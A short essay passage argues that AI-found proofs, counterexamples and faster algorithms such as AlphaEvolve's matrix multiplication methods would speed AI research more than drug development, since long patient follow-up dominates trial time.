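Scientists rarely wait for a proof before they use an idea. Physicists have calculated with Yang–Mills theory for decades without a proof that it is well defined. A proof makes the theory's foundations more secure but doesn't change its experimental predictions. Similarly, a programmer whose method works only if the Riemann hypothesis is true can run it without a proof and check whether the answers are right.

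Many theorems also establish only that something exists. The operator in Anthropic's invariant subspace paper is a counterexample, and chemists have no reason to expect one like it in their equations. Mathematicians value such examples because they show where a theory stops working.

Better algorithms have more direct uses. AlphaEvolve found improved ways to multiply matrices. Burtsev and colleagues note that this calculation is common in physics, data science and computer science. A faster method could shorten simulations in these fields and make AI models cheaper to train. That would help AI research more than drug development, because computing takes up more of the time in AI research.

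Even a perfect algorithm can save little time in a long drug trial. If the trial follows patients for five years and the statistical analysis takes two weeks, doing the analysis instantly saves less than 1% of the time. Better statistics could help more by letting a company reach a reliable answer with fewer patients, which would shorten recruitment but not the follow-up.
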